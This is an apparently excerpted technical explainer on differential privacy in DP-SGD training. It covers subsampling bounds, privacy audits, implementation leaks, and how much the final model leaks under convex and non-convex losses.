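DP-SGD puts each record into each batch with a small probability q. If a batch includes Alice, her clipped gradient moves the sum by up to C, against noise of σC, so the observer's number shifts by up to 1/σ. If the batch doesn't include her, the number doesn't shift, and the observer doesn't know which kind of batch they are looking at. Their best detection rate for one step, at a false positive rate of α, is

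(1 − q)·α + q·Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + 1/σ)

With σ = 1 and α = 1%, an observer detects Alice 9.2% of the time if she is in every batch. With q = 1%, the rate falls to 1.08%, barely above the 1% achieved by guessing. This reduction depends on keeping the batches secret, because an observer who learned which batches included Alice would see the full shift in those steps.

The bound for a whole run is a composition of t subsampled tests. It has no simple exact formula because each batch may or may not include Alice, which gives 2ᵗ possible patterns over t steps. Practitioners usually calculate the bound with numerical programs called privacy accountants. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) found a formula that is much faster to compute in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*. They treat training as an information-theoretic channel. The input is a secret, such as which of two records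 the trainer used, and the output is the sequence of intermediate parameters.

They first replace the parameters with something at least as informative, the noisy contribution of the secret record at each step. Its distribution is a mixture of 2ᵗ Gaussians, one for each pattern of batches. They then approximate the whole mixture by a single Gaussian, centred on q times the record's clipped gradient at each step. This gives a bound on the observer's *advantage*, the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates:

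advantage ≤ erf(q√t / (√2·σ)), plus an error of order √(qt)/σ

Here erf is the error function, erf(x) = 2Φ(√2·x) − 1. Suppose a trainer wants to run 5,000 steps and ensure that an observer guessing between two equally likely records is right at most 51% of the time. Without its error term, the formula gives q ≈ 0.00035σ.

The main term is the advantage in a Gaussian test with μ = 2q√t/σ. Adding noise of σC to the sum of a batch of qn records adds noise of σC/(qn) to the average. With that noise level and a sensitivity of 2C, the full-batch formula also gives 2q√t/σ. So for the same noise on the average gradient, a small random batch leaks about as much as the full dataset but requires computing far fewer gradients.

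This equivalence fails if σ is small. A single Gaussian spreads Alice's influence evenly over all the steps, but with little noise the few steps that include her stand out. Cherubin and colleagues compared their formula with a numerical accountant at q = 0.001. For σ of at least 1, the two advantages differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 epochs and by about 0.02 at 100 epochs. They advise against using the formula for σ below 1. Even above 1, support for the formula comes mainly from this numerical comparison. The proof alone gives little assurance, since √(qt)/σ is about 7 after 50 epochs at σ = 1, and an advantage can never exceed 1.

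Advantage is also a poor guide to detection at low false positive rates. In one example, the bound on advantage limits the detection rate to 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate, whereas the full trade-off curve limits it to 1.2%.

Cherubin and colleagues also bound a narrower leak, in which the observer knows everything in Alice's record except one value, such as her age. The two candidate records then differ only in that value, so their gradients may be much less than 2C apart. At each step, the trainer can try every possible value, find the largest distance between the resulting clipped gradients, and use these distances in the formula. In their experiments, the resulting bounds guaranteed much stronger protection for single attributes than for membership. This doesn't hold for every model, and they describe a contrived gradient function whose output reverses direction when the attribute changes,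 which makes the attribute as exposed as membership.

### Audits that see every step

The bound holds even against an observer with powers that few real attackers have, and researchers long suspected that it overstated how much real networks leak. Nasr, Song and colleagues tested this by playing the membership game against DP-SGD with increasingly powerful observers. The team trained the models to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a guarantee of ε = 2.

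The observers ranged from the weakest, which saw only the finished model's predictions, to the strongest, which saw every intermediate model and could insert gradients of its own choice. For the strongest observer, the audited lower bound matched the theoretical value of 2. Nasr, Song and colleagues conclude that proving a better bound for DP-SGD requires new assumptions.

That match depended on an artificial dataset, which contained either one example or none, and on thousands of training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the same kind of audit certified an ε below 1 against a theoretical 8, even though the observer saw every step. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, asked whether the bound was tight only for artificial data. Their audit works as follows:

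1. At each training step, draw two batches of ordinary data and compute their clipped gradients.
2. Add a canary gradient to one batch. It is zero for every parameter except one, where it equals C.
3. Add noise to both sums and take the inner product of each with the canary gradient.
4. Rescale the results. The score is then a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 with the canary or 0 without it.

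The ordinary gradients hardly affect the score, because they are spread over all the parameters and the canary points along only one. Each step produces one score with the canary and one without, so two training runs supply thousands of scores. The older design got only one score from each trained model. The auditor picks a cut-off, counts the errors, and calculates upper confidence limits α and β on the false positive and false negative rates. The lower bound on μ for one step is then Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

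Auditing with μ also takes far fewer scores. In a simple test, the new method needed 1,000 scores to come close to the true value, while the older method needed about 100 million. The older method converted error counts directly into ε at a δ of 10⁻⁵, so its estimate depended on events that almost never happen.

The auditors then composed the single-step results into a figure for the whole run. The table shows the averages for three datasets.

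| Theoretical ε | Audited ε on CIFAR-10 | Audited ε on Purchase (shopping records) | Audited ε on random pixels and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 7.09 | 6.94 | 7.12 |
| 16 | 13.95 | 13.80 | 15.14 |

These networks have non-convex losses, and an observer of every step gets close to the bound on all three datasets. The figures come from a Bayesian calculation, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues note that it is unclear whether its approximations yield a strictly valid lower bound. A more conservative confidence interval gives 5.80 instead of 7.09 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The audit measures only how much single steps leak, and the whole-run values are calculated from this using the composition theorem. The canary is also an artificial gradient, and a real photograph may not produce one that is as easy to detect.

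The same audit detects faulty code. In one test, the auditors clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient, while claiming ε = 1.27. The audit showed that the true ε was above 35. It also detected the error when they set the noise slightly too low, so that the true ε was 1.57. But it would probably miss a mistake in how the code draws batches, because the auditors add the canary themselves.

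### Does real code match the proof?

The standard proof for DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of gradients, but most programs divide this sum by a batch size before updating the model. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) shows that this division can leak whether a record is in the dataset. Suppose the divisor is the expected batch size, qN, where q is the sampling rate and N is the number of records. If Alice joins the dataset, the divisor rises to q(N + 1), so the noise in every parameter is multiplied by N/(N + 1). The change in each parameter is tiny, but an observer can look for it in all the parameters at once.

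With N records and d parameters, the change in noise gives a μ of about √(2d)/N per step if the observer can subtract the gradients. For 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, that is about 0.03 per step, and μ would reach about 3 after 10,000 steps. Adding more noise would not lower it, because only the ratio of the two noise levels matters.

Wang, Cui and colleagues prove that for a dataset of fixed size, the guarantee for this version of DP-SGD disappears as the number of parameters grows. In programs that divide by the actual size of each batch instead, the guarantee weakens towards a limit that depends on q. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the calculation is exact, so the extra leakage is real. For smaller q, they prove only that their guarantee is weaker than the standard one, and part of the gap could come from their method of proof.

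They also audited the code of four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The audits compared datasets of four and five records, for which the noise shrinks by a fifth, because larger audits took too much computing time. Their evidence for realistic dataset sizes is theoretical.

The problem doesn't affect the full-batch bound, because that bound compares two datasets of the same size, so the divisor is the same for both. A trainer who compares datasets of different sizes can avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed number that doesn't depend on the data. The Opacus versions that Wang, Cui and colleagues examined have divided by the actual batch size, the expected size, and most recently the expected size rounded down.

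The formulas for random batches also assume that each record enters each batch independently. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset once per epoch and cut it into equal batches, which is faster, but many developers still report the ε for independent sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) cites earlier proofs that shuffling has a weaker guarantee, and proves a limit on what either shuffling or independent sampling can achieve in one epoch of M steps.

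Their argument uses a simple test in which the observer reduces each step to one number, as before, and checks whether the largest exceeds 1/σ. Without Alice, all M numbers are standard normal draws, so if 1/σ is at least √(2 ln M), the largest exceeds 1/σ with a probability of at most 1/√(4π ln M). With her, a shuffled epoch uses her record exactly once, which shifts one number in an unknown position up by 1/σ, so the largest exceeds 1/σ at least half the time.

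For the ImageNet photographs with batches of 256, M is about 5,000. If σ is below 0.24, the theorem guarantees that the observer's true positive rate exceeds their false positive rate by at least 45 percentage points. With independent sampling, the guaranteed gap is about 28 points, since Alice has a 37% chance of never entering a batch. Even with 5.8 billion image–text pairs, the minimum σ only falls to 0.17.

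The theorem doesn't show that σ = 0.24 is enough for privacy. It also doesn't rule out values of ε that many developers accept, because a gap of 45 points only implies that ε is at least about 1.

Ertan and van Dijk also trained networks with the minimum noise. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the minimum σ is 0.29, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy after 25 epochs from 82.2% to 43.4%. The accuracy of a text classifier with 136 million parameters fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. They used optimiser settings tuned for training without noise, which partly explains these drops. The CIFAR-10 model that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues audited reached 79% accuracy at ε = 8, which over many epochs requires a σ above 0.29. Larger batches are one way to tolerate more noise, because the trainer divides the noise by the batch size.

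## How much does the final model leak when the loss is convex?

The final model still carries a trace of Alice's record, but the noise added in later training steps blurs it. If the loss is convex, leakage can stop growing after a certain point, even if training continues. This also requires either that the loss be strongly convex or that the parameters stay inside a bounded region.

As before, L is the sensitivity of a single gradient, and L/(nσ) is the μ of one full-batch step, which is 0.1 for the hospital. Now c is the *contraction factor*, the largest factor by which a step can multiply the distance between two parameter settings. A contractive step has c ≤ 1.

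### One pass over the data

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved the first bound of this kind in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*. They studied noisy SGD that goes through n records once, in a fixed order, using one record per step. Suppose one run uses Alice's record at step t and another uses someone else's record there. The two runs behave identically until step t, when the different gradients push the parameters up to ηL apart. After that, both runs process the same records.

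If the later steps did nothing but add noise, the calculation would be easy. Step t and the n − t steps after it each add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ησ, which makes ησ√(n + 1 − t) in total. The observer would have to tell apart two Gaussians whose centres are ηL apart, so

μ = L / (σ√(n + 1 − t))

Real steps also move the parameters along a gradient that depends on where the parameters are. For a convex, β-smooth loss and a step size of at most 2/β, these moves are contractive, so they can't widen the gap between the two runs. If they could, the trace might outgrow the noise. Feldman and colleagues prove that no sequence of contractive steps leaves the trace easier to detect than adding noise alone would, an effect they call *amplification by iteration*. Their proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A later method by Bok and colleagues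 gives the same μ for the whole trade-off curve.

With 10,000 records and σ = L, the last record has μ = 1 and the first has μ = 0.01, which is almost perfect privacy. The order can be public, whereas random batches must stay secret, which is hard when the records are stored on thousands of phones.

A trainer can work around the unequal protection. If the last 1,000 of the 10,000 records come from volunteers who don't mind exposure, the least protected of the other 9,000 people has a μ of only 0.03. A trainer without volunteers can stop at a randomly chosen step, which spreads the risk of coming last over everybody.

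Most training makes many passes over the data, and each pass leaves a new trace of Alice's record. The 2018 bound therefore grows without limit with the number of passes, just as the composition bound does.

### A loss that curves upward

Strong convexity changes this, and a one-parameter example shows how. Suppose the hospital wants the average of 10,000 measurements that lie in a range of width 20. It finds the average by noisy gradient descent on the full dataset, with the loss (γ/2)(w − z)² for a measurement z and with γ = 0.1. The gradient is γ(w − z), so two records' gradients differ by at most 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is the value of L in the earlier run. The noise is also the same, σ = 0.002, and the step size is η = 0.1. Each step computes

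new w = (1 − ηγ)·w + ηγ·(average of the measurements) + noise

The contraction factor is c = 1 − ηγ = 0.99. At every step, replacing Alice's measurement with someone else's changes the middle term by at most s = ηL/n = 0.00002, always in the same direction.

By the end of training, a push that happened k steps earlier has shrunk to cᵏs. Adding up the pushes from t steps gives the distance between the centres of the two possible distributions of w:

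s(1 + c + … + cᵗ⁻¹) = s(1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c)

The noise shrinks in the same way, but independent noises add up by their squares, so the final standard deviation is

ησ√(1 + c² + … + c²ᵗ⁻²) = ησ√((1 − c²ᵗ)/(1 − c²))

Both distributions are Gaussian with this same standard deviation, so μ is the distance divided by the standard deviation. After cancelling,

μ = (L/(nσ)) · √[ ((1 − cᵗ)/(1 + cᵗ)) · ((1 + c)/(1 − c)) ]

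At t = 1, μ is L/(nσ), the usual value for one step. As t grows, cᵗ vanishes and μ approaches (L/(nσ))·√((1 + c)/(1 − c)). For the hospital, this limit is 0.1 × √199, or about 1.41. For an observer who sees the full sequence, μ reaches this value after 199 steps.

| Steps | μ, full sequence | μ, final model | Detection at 1% false positives, full sequence | Detection at 1% false positives, final model |
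|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| 400 | 2 | 1.39 | 37.2% | 17.3% |
| 900 | 3 | 1.41 | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.41 | over 99.99% | 18.0% |

For the first hundred steps, keeping the earlier iterates secret gives the hospital almost no extra protection. After 10,000 steps, it lowers the detection rate from near certainty to 18%. By then w has settled into random fluctuation around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and replacing Alice's measurement shifts the centre of that fluctuation by at most 0.002. More steps don't change the standard deviation or this bound.

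The limit depends heavily on the curvature. It is 0.49 when c = 0.92 and 2.0 when c = 0.995. A trainer can lower c by adding a larger penalty on the parameters, but this also pulls the model away from the best fit.

### Every strongly convex loss

Real losses aren't quadratic, and their iterates don't have a simple Gaussian distribution. In 2021 Chourasia, Ye and Shokri proved that the final model's leakage still levels off for every smooth, strongly convex loss, provided each step uses the full dataset. They treated noisy gradient descent as an approximation to a continuous random motion called Langevin diffusion. Ye and Shokri extended the result to mini-batches a year later. Altschuler and Talwar independently proved the mini-batch result with a version of Feldman and colleagues' argument. They found that with a step size of 2/(β + γ), the leakage stops growing after about β/γ steps, ignoring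 logarithmic factors.

All of these proofs bound Rényi divergences, and converting these bounds to ε or detection rates loses some precision. Bok and colleagues worked with the trade-off curve directly. They proved that the formula above is a valid guarantee for every strongly convex and smooth loss with full batches and a step size below 2/β, if c is the larger of |1 − ηγ| and |1 − ηβ|. For step sizes up to 2/(β + γ), c is 1 − ηγ, and the guarantee is the best possible because the quadratic loss attains it. They say that no one previously had an exact result for more than one step, except for quadratics.

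### How the proof works

Run A trains on data that includes Alice's record, and run B trains on the same data with someone else's record in its place. The proof uses a hypothetical third run, C, that starts at B's position and ends exactly at A's. In between, C takes B's gradient step from its own position, is nudged towards A, and gets the same noise as A.

C and B apply the same rule and add noise of the same size, so they differ only in the nudges. A nudge of length at most a, under noise with standard deviation ησ, contributes at most a/(ησ) to μ, as in the analysis of a single noisy step. The squares of these contributions add, so the total is at most √(a₁² + a₂² + …)/(ησ). Since C finishes at A's position, this bound also limits how well anyone can distinguish A's final model from B's.

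Next compare C with A, to find out how large the nudges must be. Let z be the distance between them. During one step,

- the gradient step multiplies z by at most c;
- Alice's record adds at most s = ηL/n;
- the nudge removes a.

So the new distance is at most cz + s − a, and the analyst has to choose nudges that bring it to zero by the last step.

The proof uses the convexity of the loss only when it multiplies by c. With one parameter, a gradient step multiplies a small gap by 1 − ηf″, where f″ is the curvature of the loss. Convexity means f″ is never negative, and smoothness means it never exceeds β. If η is at most 2/β, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can't grow. Strong convexity keeps f″ at γ or above, so the multiplier is below 1. Without convexity, f″ can be negative, which makes the multiplier exceed 1. The gap can then grow, and the proof fails.

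With many parameters, the proof needs an inequality that holds for every convex, β-smooth function:

(∇f(u) − ∇f(v))·(u − v) ≥ ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²/β

If we take a gradient step of size η from both u and v and expand the square of the new distance between them, the inequality implies that the squared distance falls by at least η(2/β − η)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖², which is nonnegative when η ≤ 2/β.

The remaining step is to choose the cheapest nudges. An early nudge shrinks along with everything else before the end of training, so it closes less of the final gap than a late nudge of the same length. Following the distance from the start, where all three runs coincide, to the end, where it must be zero, gives the condition

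a_t + c·a_(t−1) + … + cᵗ⁻¹·a_1 = s(1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the nudges that meet this condition with the smallest sum of squares are proportional to c^(t−k) at step k. Dividing the square root of that sum by ησ gives the same μ as for the quadratic, so the upper limit for all strongly convex losses is exactly the quadratic's leakage.

With c = 0.99 and a long run, the last 100 steps account for 87% of the sum of squares, and the last 200 for 98%. Composition, by contrast, counts every step equally.

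### Why convexity alone is not enough

As c approaches 1, the formula approaches (L/(nσ))√t, which is the composition bound for the full sequence. The linear loss that makes this bound exact has c equal to 1, so the steps never shrink the gap created by Alice's record. After t full-batch steps, the two centres are ts apart and the noise has a standard deviation of ησ√t, so the ratio is again (L/(nσ))√t.

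With a linear loss, full batches and no limit on the parameters, the final model leaks as much as the full sequence of iterates. An observer who sees the full sequence does best by adding up the evidence from all the updates, and the final model minus the starting point is already the sum of the updates. If the hospital's loss were linear, its final model would reach μ = 10 after 10,000 steps.

A linear loss has no minimum, so nobody would train on one without limiting the parameters. But ordinary logistic regression without a penalty also has no contraction factor below 1 that holds everywhere, because its loss approaches a straight line on both sides.

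Random batches reduce the leakage in the linear case. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) calculated this leakage exactly for DP-SGD in *The Last Iterate Advantage*. If each of T batches includes Alice with probability q, her record enters a random number of them. The final model shows only the total, under noise of variance σ²T in units of the clipping length, so an observer can't look for the particular steps in which she stood out. With the settings of an image-classification run that used batches of 256, ε is 14 for the full sequence of updates but 6.7 for the final model of a linear loss. With batches of 4,096, the figures are 8 and 6.3. Steinke and colleagues also use this calculation as a rough estimate for neural networks, where it isn't a guarantee.

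The linear-loss value isn't quite a guarantee for all convex losses either. In an example with three steps, q = 0.1 and σ = 1, the linear loss gives ε = 2.222 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding a quadratic penalty that halves the parameters at every step raises ε to 2.274. This can't happen with full batches, because more curvature always lowers the ε given by the exact formula. Across the range of settings Steinke and colleagues searched, ε for the penalised loss exceeded the worst linear value by at most 3%.

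### Keeping the parameters in a bounded region

Instead of adding a penalty, a trainer can keep the parameters in a region of diameter D, as Altschuler and Talwar's version of noisy SGD does. Before they studied this case, it was unclear whether the leakage would stay finite. They note that without strong convexity, noisy SGD could plausibly memorise its training data over a long run.

They proved that it doesn't, and the run-C argument shows why. The move back into the region is contractive if the region is convex, which is the second place where convexity comes in. Two runs inside the region are never more than D apart, whatever happened earlier. So the analyst can start run C only R steps before the end, at a cost of having to close a gap of D. With c = 1, the nudges must add up to D + Rs, and the cheapest choice makes them all equal. The sum of their squares is then

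R(D/R + s)² = D²/R + 2Ds + Rs²

If R is small, C has to cross the region in a few large jumps, and if R is large, it has to make up for many pushes from Alice's record. The best choice is R = D/s = Dn/(ηL), where the sum is 4Ds and

μ = (2/σ)·√(LD/(ηn))

Bok and colleagues derived this version, ignoring a small correction for when Dn/(ηL) isn't a whole number. It doesn't depend on the length of training. Composition gives the same value after 4Dn/(ηL) steps, so the final model's guarantee follows composition up to that point and stays constant after that. Dn/(ηL) is the number of steps Alice's pushes would need to move the parameters from one end of the region to the other.

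A privacy guarantee can stop growing with the number of steps and still be too weak to be useful. Suppose the hospital drops its penalty and keeps the parameters in a region of diameter 1. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.002, the guarantee levels off only after 200,000 steps, at μ ≈ 45, which provides no meaningful privacy. With ten times the noise and a step size of 1, which is allowed if β is at most 2, it levels off after 20,000 steps at μ = 1.41. With these same settings, composition would give μ = 10 after a million steps. Shrinking the region also lowers the plateau, but a region that is too small may exclude every good model.

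Altschuler and Talwar's own theorem also covers random batches. They split the noise in each of the last R steps into two parts. One part hides Alice's gradients in those steps, with the leak bounded by composition for random batches, and the other blurs the gap of up to D that the earlier steps may have left. The theorem requires the noise on the average gradient to be more than 11 times the largest contribution one gradient can make to that average. With less noise, a trainer can still compute a bound numerically.

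Altschuler and Talwar showed that a better proof could not remove the plateau, using a linear loss on an interval of length D. Every record has zero loss except Alice's, which pushes the parameter to the right. Without her record, the parameter moves at random and, by symmetry, finishes in the right half of the interval half the time. With her record, it finishes there almost every time. Even if the parameter is at the far left end with 0.75·Dn/(ηL) steps left, the push carries it three quarters of the way across on average, and the noise over those steps has a standard deviation of only about 3% of D.

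From this they derive a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant factor, for any number of training steps. The constant in the proof is 10⁻⁷, which they did not try to improve, and the lower bound assumes that the noise isn't too large relative to the region. Under that assumption, leakage grows in proportion to √t, up to constant factors, until about Dn/(ηL) steps and then stops growing.

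This result depends on a constant step size. Many people reduce the step size during training, and smaller late steps take longer to mask the influence of earlier ones. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the bound on ε grows like t^(1/4), which is slower than composition's √t but still has no limit.

### Logistic regression on handwritten digits

Bok and colleagues tested how useful the theory is on a small practical problem, regularized logistic regression on the MNIST digits. They divided the 60,000 training images into 40 batches of 1,500 and used the batches in the same order in every epoch. They clipped each gradient to length 5, so L is 10, and set η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01. The penalty was (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 0.002, which makes c = 1 − ηλ = 0.9999.

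With batches in a fixed order, Alice's record is used once every 40 steps. The 39 steps in between add noise and slightly shrink the trace it leaves. The table shows the guaranteed ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The earlier method is Ye and Shokri's Rényi bound.

| Epochs | Composition | Earlier final-model bound | New final-model bound | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 90.1% |
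| 100 | 49.88 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.83 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 91.4% |

Hiding the iterates achieves less than the gap between 83.83 and 7.58 suggests. The composition bound is so high mainly because the batches come in a known order. If the trainer draws random batches, composition gives about 10.11 after 200 epochs, with the same accuracy. The new bound is a quarter lower than that, and after 50 epochs the two are almost equal (4.44 against 4.34).

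The new bound also hasn't levelled off after 200 epochs. It has reached μ = 1.59, and its limit for these settings is about 2.4. The penalty is so weak that a record's influence takes thousands of steps to fade. Doubling the penalty lowers ε after 200 epochs to 7.09 and the accuracy to 91.0%. Nothing can help the people in the last batch much, since a single use of a record gives μ = 0.67 and no later step adds noise to cover it.

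The guarantee improves enough to make longer training worthwhile. Going from 50 to 200 epochs raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and ε by about 3, whereas ε would rise by nearly 6 under composition with random batches.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The exact formula cannot be improved for full batches, strongly convex losses and unrestricted parameters, but there is room for improvement with random batches or bounded regions. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) reports that Chien and Li (2025) proved a strictly better bound for smooth, strongly convex losses on a bounded region.

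Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, finds that when every batch has a fixed size, a Rényi calculation can give a smaller ε than the supposedly lossless methods for some settings, because it can use a less pessimistic pair of worst-case distributions. This lowers the composition bound in those settings but doesn't change the final-model bounds, which he describes as resting on restrictive assumptions such as convexity.

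Watkins and Arora instead have the trainer draw one random vector before training and add it to the gradient at every step of otherwise ordinary gradient descent. For penalised models such as logistic regression, they prove a differential privacy guarantee for the iterate after N steps. As N grows, this guarantee approaches the known one for the exact minimum of the perturbed loss, and the difference shrinks geometrically. The guarantee does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters, and it requires a number of steps roughly proportional to β/γ.

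This scheme relies entirely on secrecy during training. An observer who sees two successive updates can subtract one from the other, which cancels the noise because it is the same in both. This leaves the exact difference between two gradients, which the strict observer can compare with the value expected without Alice's record. Noisy SGD, which adds fresh noise at every step, at least limits the full-sequence observer to a finite μ.

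## Does the final-model bound hold for every non-convex loss?

The final-model bound does not hold for every non-convex loss. Researchers have built non-convex losses for which the final model leaks as much as the full sequence of iterates. The proof for convex losses requires every gradient step to be contractive. The counterexamples use steps that push runs with and without Alice's record far apart, so a small effect of her record grows until later noise can't hide it.

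### Two valleys

The loss f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 has valleys at w = −1 and w = 1, with a ridge between them at w = 0. Its gradient is w³ − w, so a gradient step of size 0.1 takes w to 1.1w − 0.1w³. This step multiplies a small gap between two runs by about 0.8 near the bottom of either valley and by about 1.1 near the ridge.

Suppose that early in training the parameter is at 0.01 if the dataset includes Alice's record and at −0.01 if it doesn't. Without noise, 60 more steps take the two runs to 0.96 and −0.96. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the run that starts at 0.01 ends in the right-hand valley about 68% of the time, and the other run about 32% of the time. Inside a valley, the noise spreads the parameter by only about 0.017 around the minimum, so a run practically never crosses back over the ridge, and a million further steps would do almost nothing to hide whether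 the dataset includes Alice's record. If the loss had a single valley and each step multiplied the gap between the runs by 0.8, the same gap of 0.02 would shrink to about 0.0002 within 20 steps, which is far smaller than the noise.

Altschuler and Talwar saw this as the main obstacle to extending their result. A loss with several valleys divides the possible parameter settings into *basins of attraction*, the regions from which gradient descent leads to each valley. Steps can't be contractive at the boundary between basins. A gradient step doesn't move a point that is already at the bottom of a valley. If steps were contractive, a point on the straight line between two valley bottoms couldn't move further from either of them, so it would have to stay where it is. The gradient would then be zero all along the line, and the loss would be flat there, with no ridge between the valleys.

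Neural networks have such ridges too. In the one-unit network v·tanh(ux), a ridge separates any useful setting (u, v) from its mirror image (−u, −v). So if (u, v) is a minimum, gradient steps on this network can't all be contractive.

This argument shows that the convex proof does not carry over to non-convex losses, but it does not show how much the final model leaks. In the two-valley example, the final model reveals little more than which valley the run ended in, however often training used Alice's record. Over a long run, its leakage can stay far below the composition bound, which it could reach only if it contained the evidence from every step.

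### A loss that keeps a running total

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss that stores this evidence. The idea comes from the full-sequence observer's best test, which is a sum. At each step, the observer of a DP-SGD run can extract one number v, measured in units of the clipping length. It is pure noise if the batch lacks Alice's record and noise plus 1 if the batch contains it. The observer works out how much more probable v is if Alice is in the dataset than if she isn't, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results over all steps. If each batch includes her with probability q, the term for one step is

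log(1 − q + q · p₁(v)/p₀(v))

where p₁ and p₀ are the normal densities with standard deviation σ, centred on 1 and 0.

The final-model observer normally can't calculate this sum, because later updates blur the individual values of v. But the gradient of a non-convex loss can depend on the current parameters in almost any way, so Annamalai wrote the test into the gradient. The model has a single parameter, and each record is a single number, which is 1 for Alice and 0 for everyone else. After the first step, each update works as follows:

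1. Round the parameter to the nearest 10. The rounded value is the running total of the evidence, and the remainder is the latest v.
2. Calculate the term for v from the formula above.
3. Round the term to two decimal places and multiply it by 1,000, which makes it a multiple of 10.
4. Add the result to the parameter and subtract v. The new noise, plus 1 if the batch includes Alice, becomes the next v.

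Suppose σ = 1 and every batch contains every record, so the term is v − 0.5. If the first iterate is 1.37, the running total is 0 and v is 1.37, so the term is 0.87. The next update multiplies the term by 1,000, which makes the total 870. Fresh noise then brings the parameter to, say, 870.42. Now v is 0.42 and the term is −0.08, which lowers the total to 790, and fresh noise brings the parameter to 789.4. If training stops here, an observer who sees only 789.4 can apply the procedure once more. This time v is −0.6 and the term is −1.10, so the total becomes −310. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.31, the same value the full-sequence observer gets by adding 0.87, −0.08 and −1.10.

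In this example, two runs whose values of v differ by 0.2 are 200 apart one step later, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. The step multiplies the gap by 1,000, but the convex proof requires a factor of at most 1.

Clipping limits each example's gradient to length 1, so a single record can't move the parameter by 870. Annamalai therefore divides each move equally among all the records in the batch. This requires a very large dataset, partly because the size of a random batch varies. If q = 0.01 and there are ten billion records, a batch has about 100 million records, give or take 10,000, and a move of 870 is off by about 0.09. With 10,000 records, a batch would have about 100, give or take 10, and the error of about 87 would corrupt the stored total. Each record's share would also be 8.7, far above the clipping limit.

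Annamalai audited the construction on two datasets, one of ten billion zeros and one with the same zeros plus a single 1. He ran DP-SGD 10,000 times, half on each dataset, and used only the final iterates to guess which dataset each run had used. The audit covered theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in two settings, q = 0.1 with 100 steps and q = 0.01 with 1,024 steps. In every case, the measured ε matched the theoretical value for an observer who sees all the iterates.

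Some measured values were slightly above the theoretical ones. Annamalai attributes this to leaving out confidence intervals, and the theoretical values were within two standard deviations of the measurements. The audit therefore gives an estimate, not a certified lower bound. The conclusion doesn't depend on the audit, because the construction itself shows why the final iterate contains the result of the best test, apart from small rounding errors.

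With random batches, a final model trained on a linear loss leaks less than the full sequence of updates because it reveals only their sum. Annamalai's loss removes this advantage by doing the observer's test at each step, before the next update obscures the result. With σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,024 steps, theory predicts a large gap for a linear loss between an observer who sees only the final model and one who sees every update. The audited trade-off curve for Annamalai's loss followed the full-sequence prediction.

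The example is highly artificial. It has one parameter, the dataset is almost entirely zeros, and the loss contains the sampling rate, noise level and expected batch size as constants. Annamalai replies that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee must hold for any loss and any pair of neighbouring datasets, including degenerate ones. This is a good answer if the goal is a theorem about all losses.

### One push that never fades

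Annamalai's loss uses Alice's record throughout training. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied a case that should be better for privacy, in which her gradient enters only the first step and all later steps use other people's data. For convex losses, amplification by iteration helps most in this case.

Measure distances so that the longest gradient allowed for one example moves the parameter by 1. After the first step, the parameter is a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on 1 with Alice and on 0 without her. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is suitable, Feldman and colleagues' bound after T steps is

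μ = 1/(σ√T)

With σ = 1, μ falls from 1 after the first step to 0.2 after 25 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

Cebere and colleagues looked for a loss that would prevent the decay. They let the auditor choose the loss landscape before training starts, subject to clipping, so that a batch of B examples can move the parameter by at most B. Their landscape has a ridge at ½, halfway between the two possible centres. On either side, all B examples push the parameter away from the ridge as hard as clipping allows. The side the parameter lands on after the first step is the best yes-or-no evidence about Alice, and every later step reinforces it. The auditor can choose this landscape without seeing the intermediate iterates, so it is allowed when the observer sees only the final model.

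The audit of the final iterate covered runs of up to 25 steps, with batch size B from 1 to 16 and σ from 1 to 8. The result depends on how B compares with σ.

If the batch is large relative to the noise, the trace of Alice's record doesn't fade. With B = 16 and σ = 1, the second step moves the parameter 16 units away from the ridge, and noise of size 1 is too small to bring it back. At this batch size, the audited leakage matched the theoretical bound at every noise level tested. Hiding the intermediate iterates gave Alice no extra privacy, even though training never used her record again.

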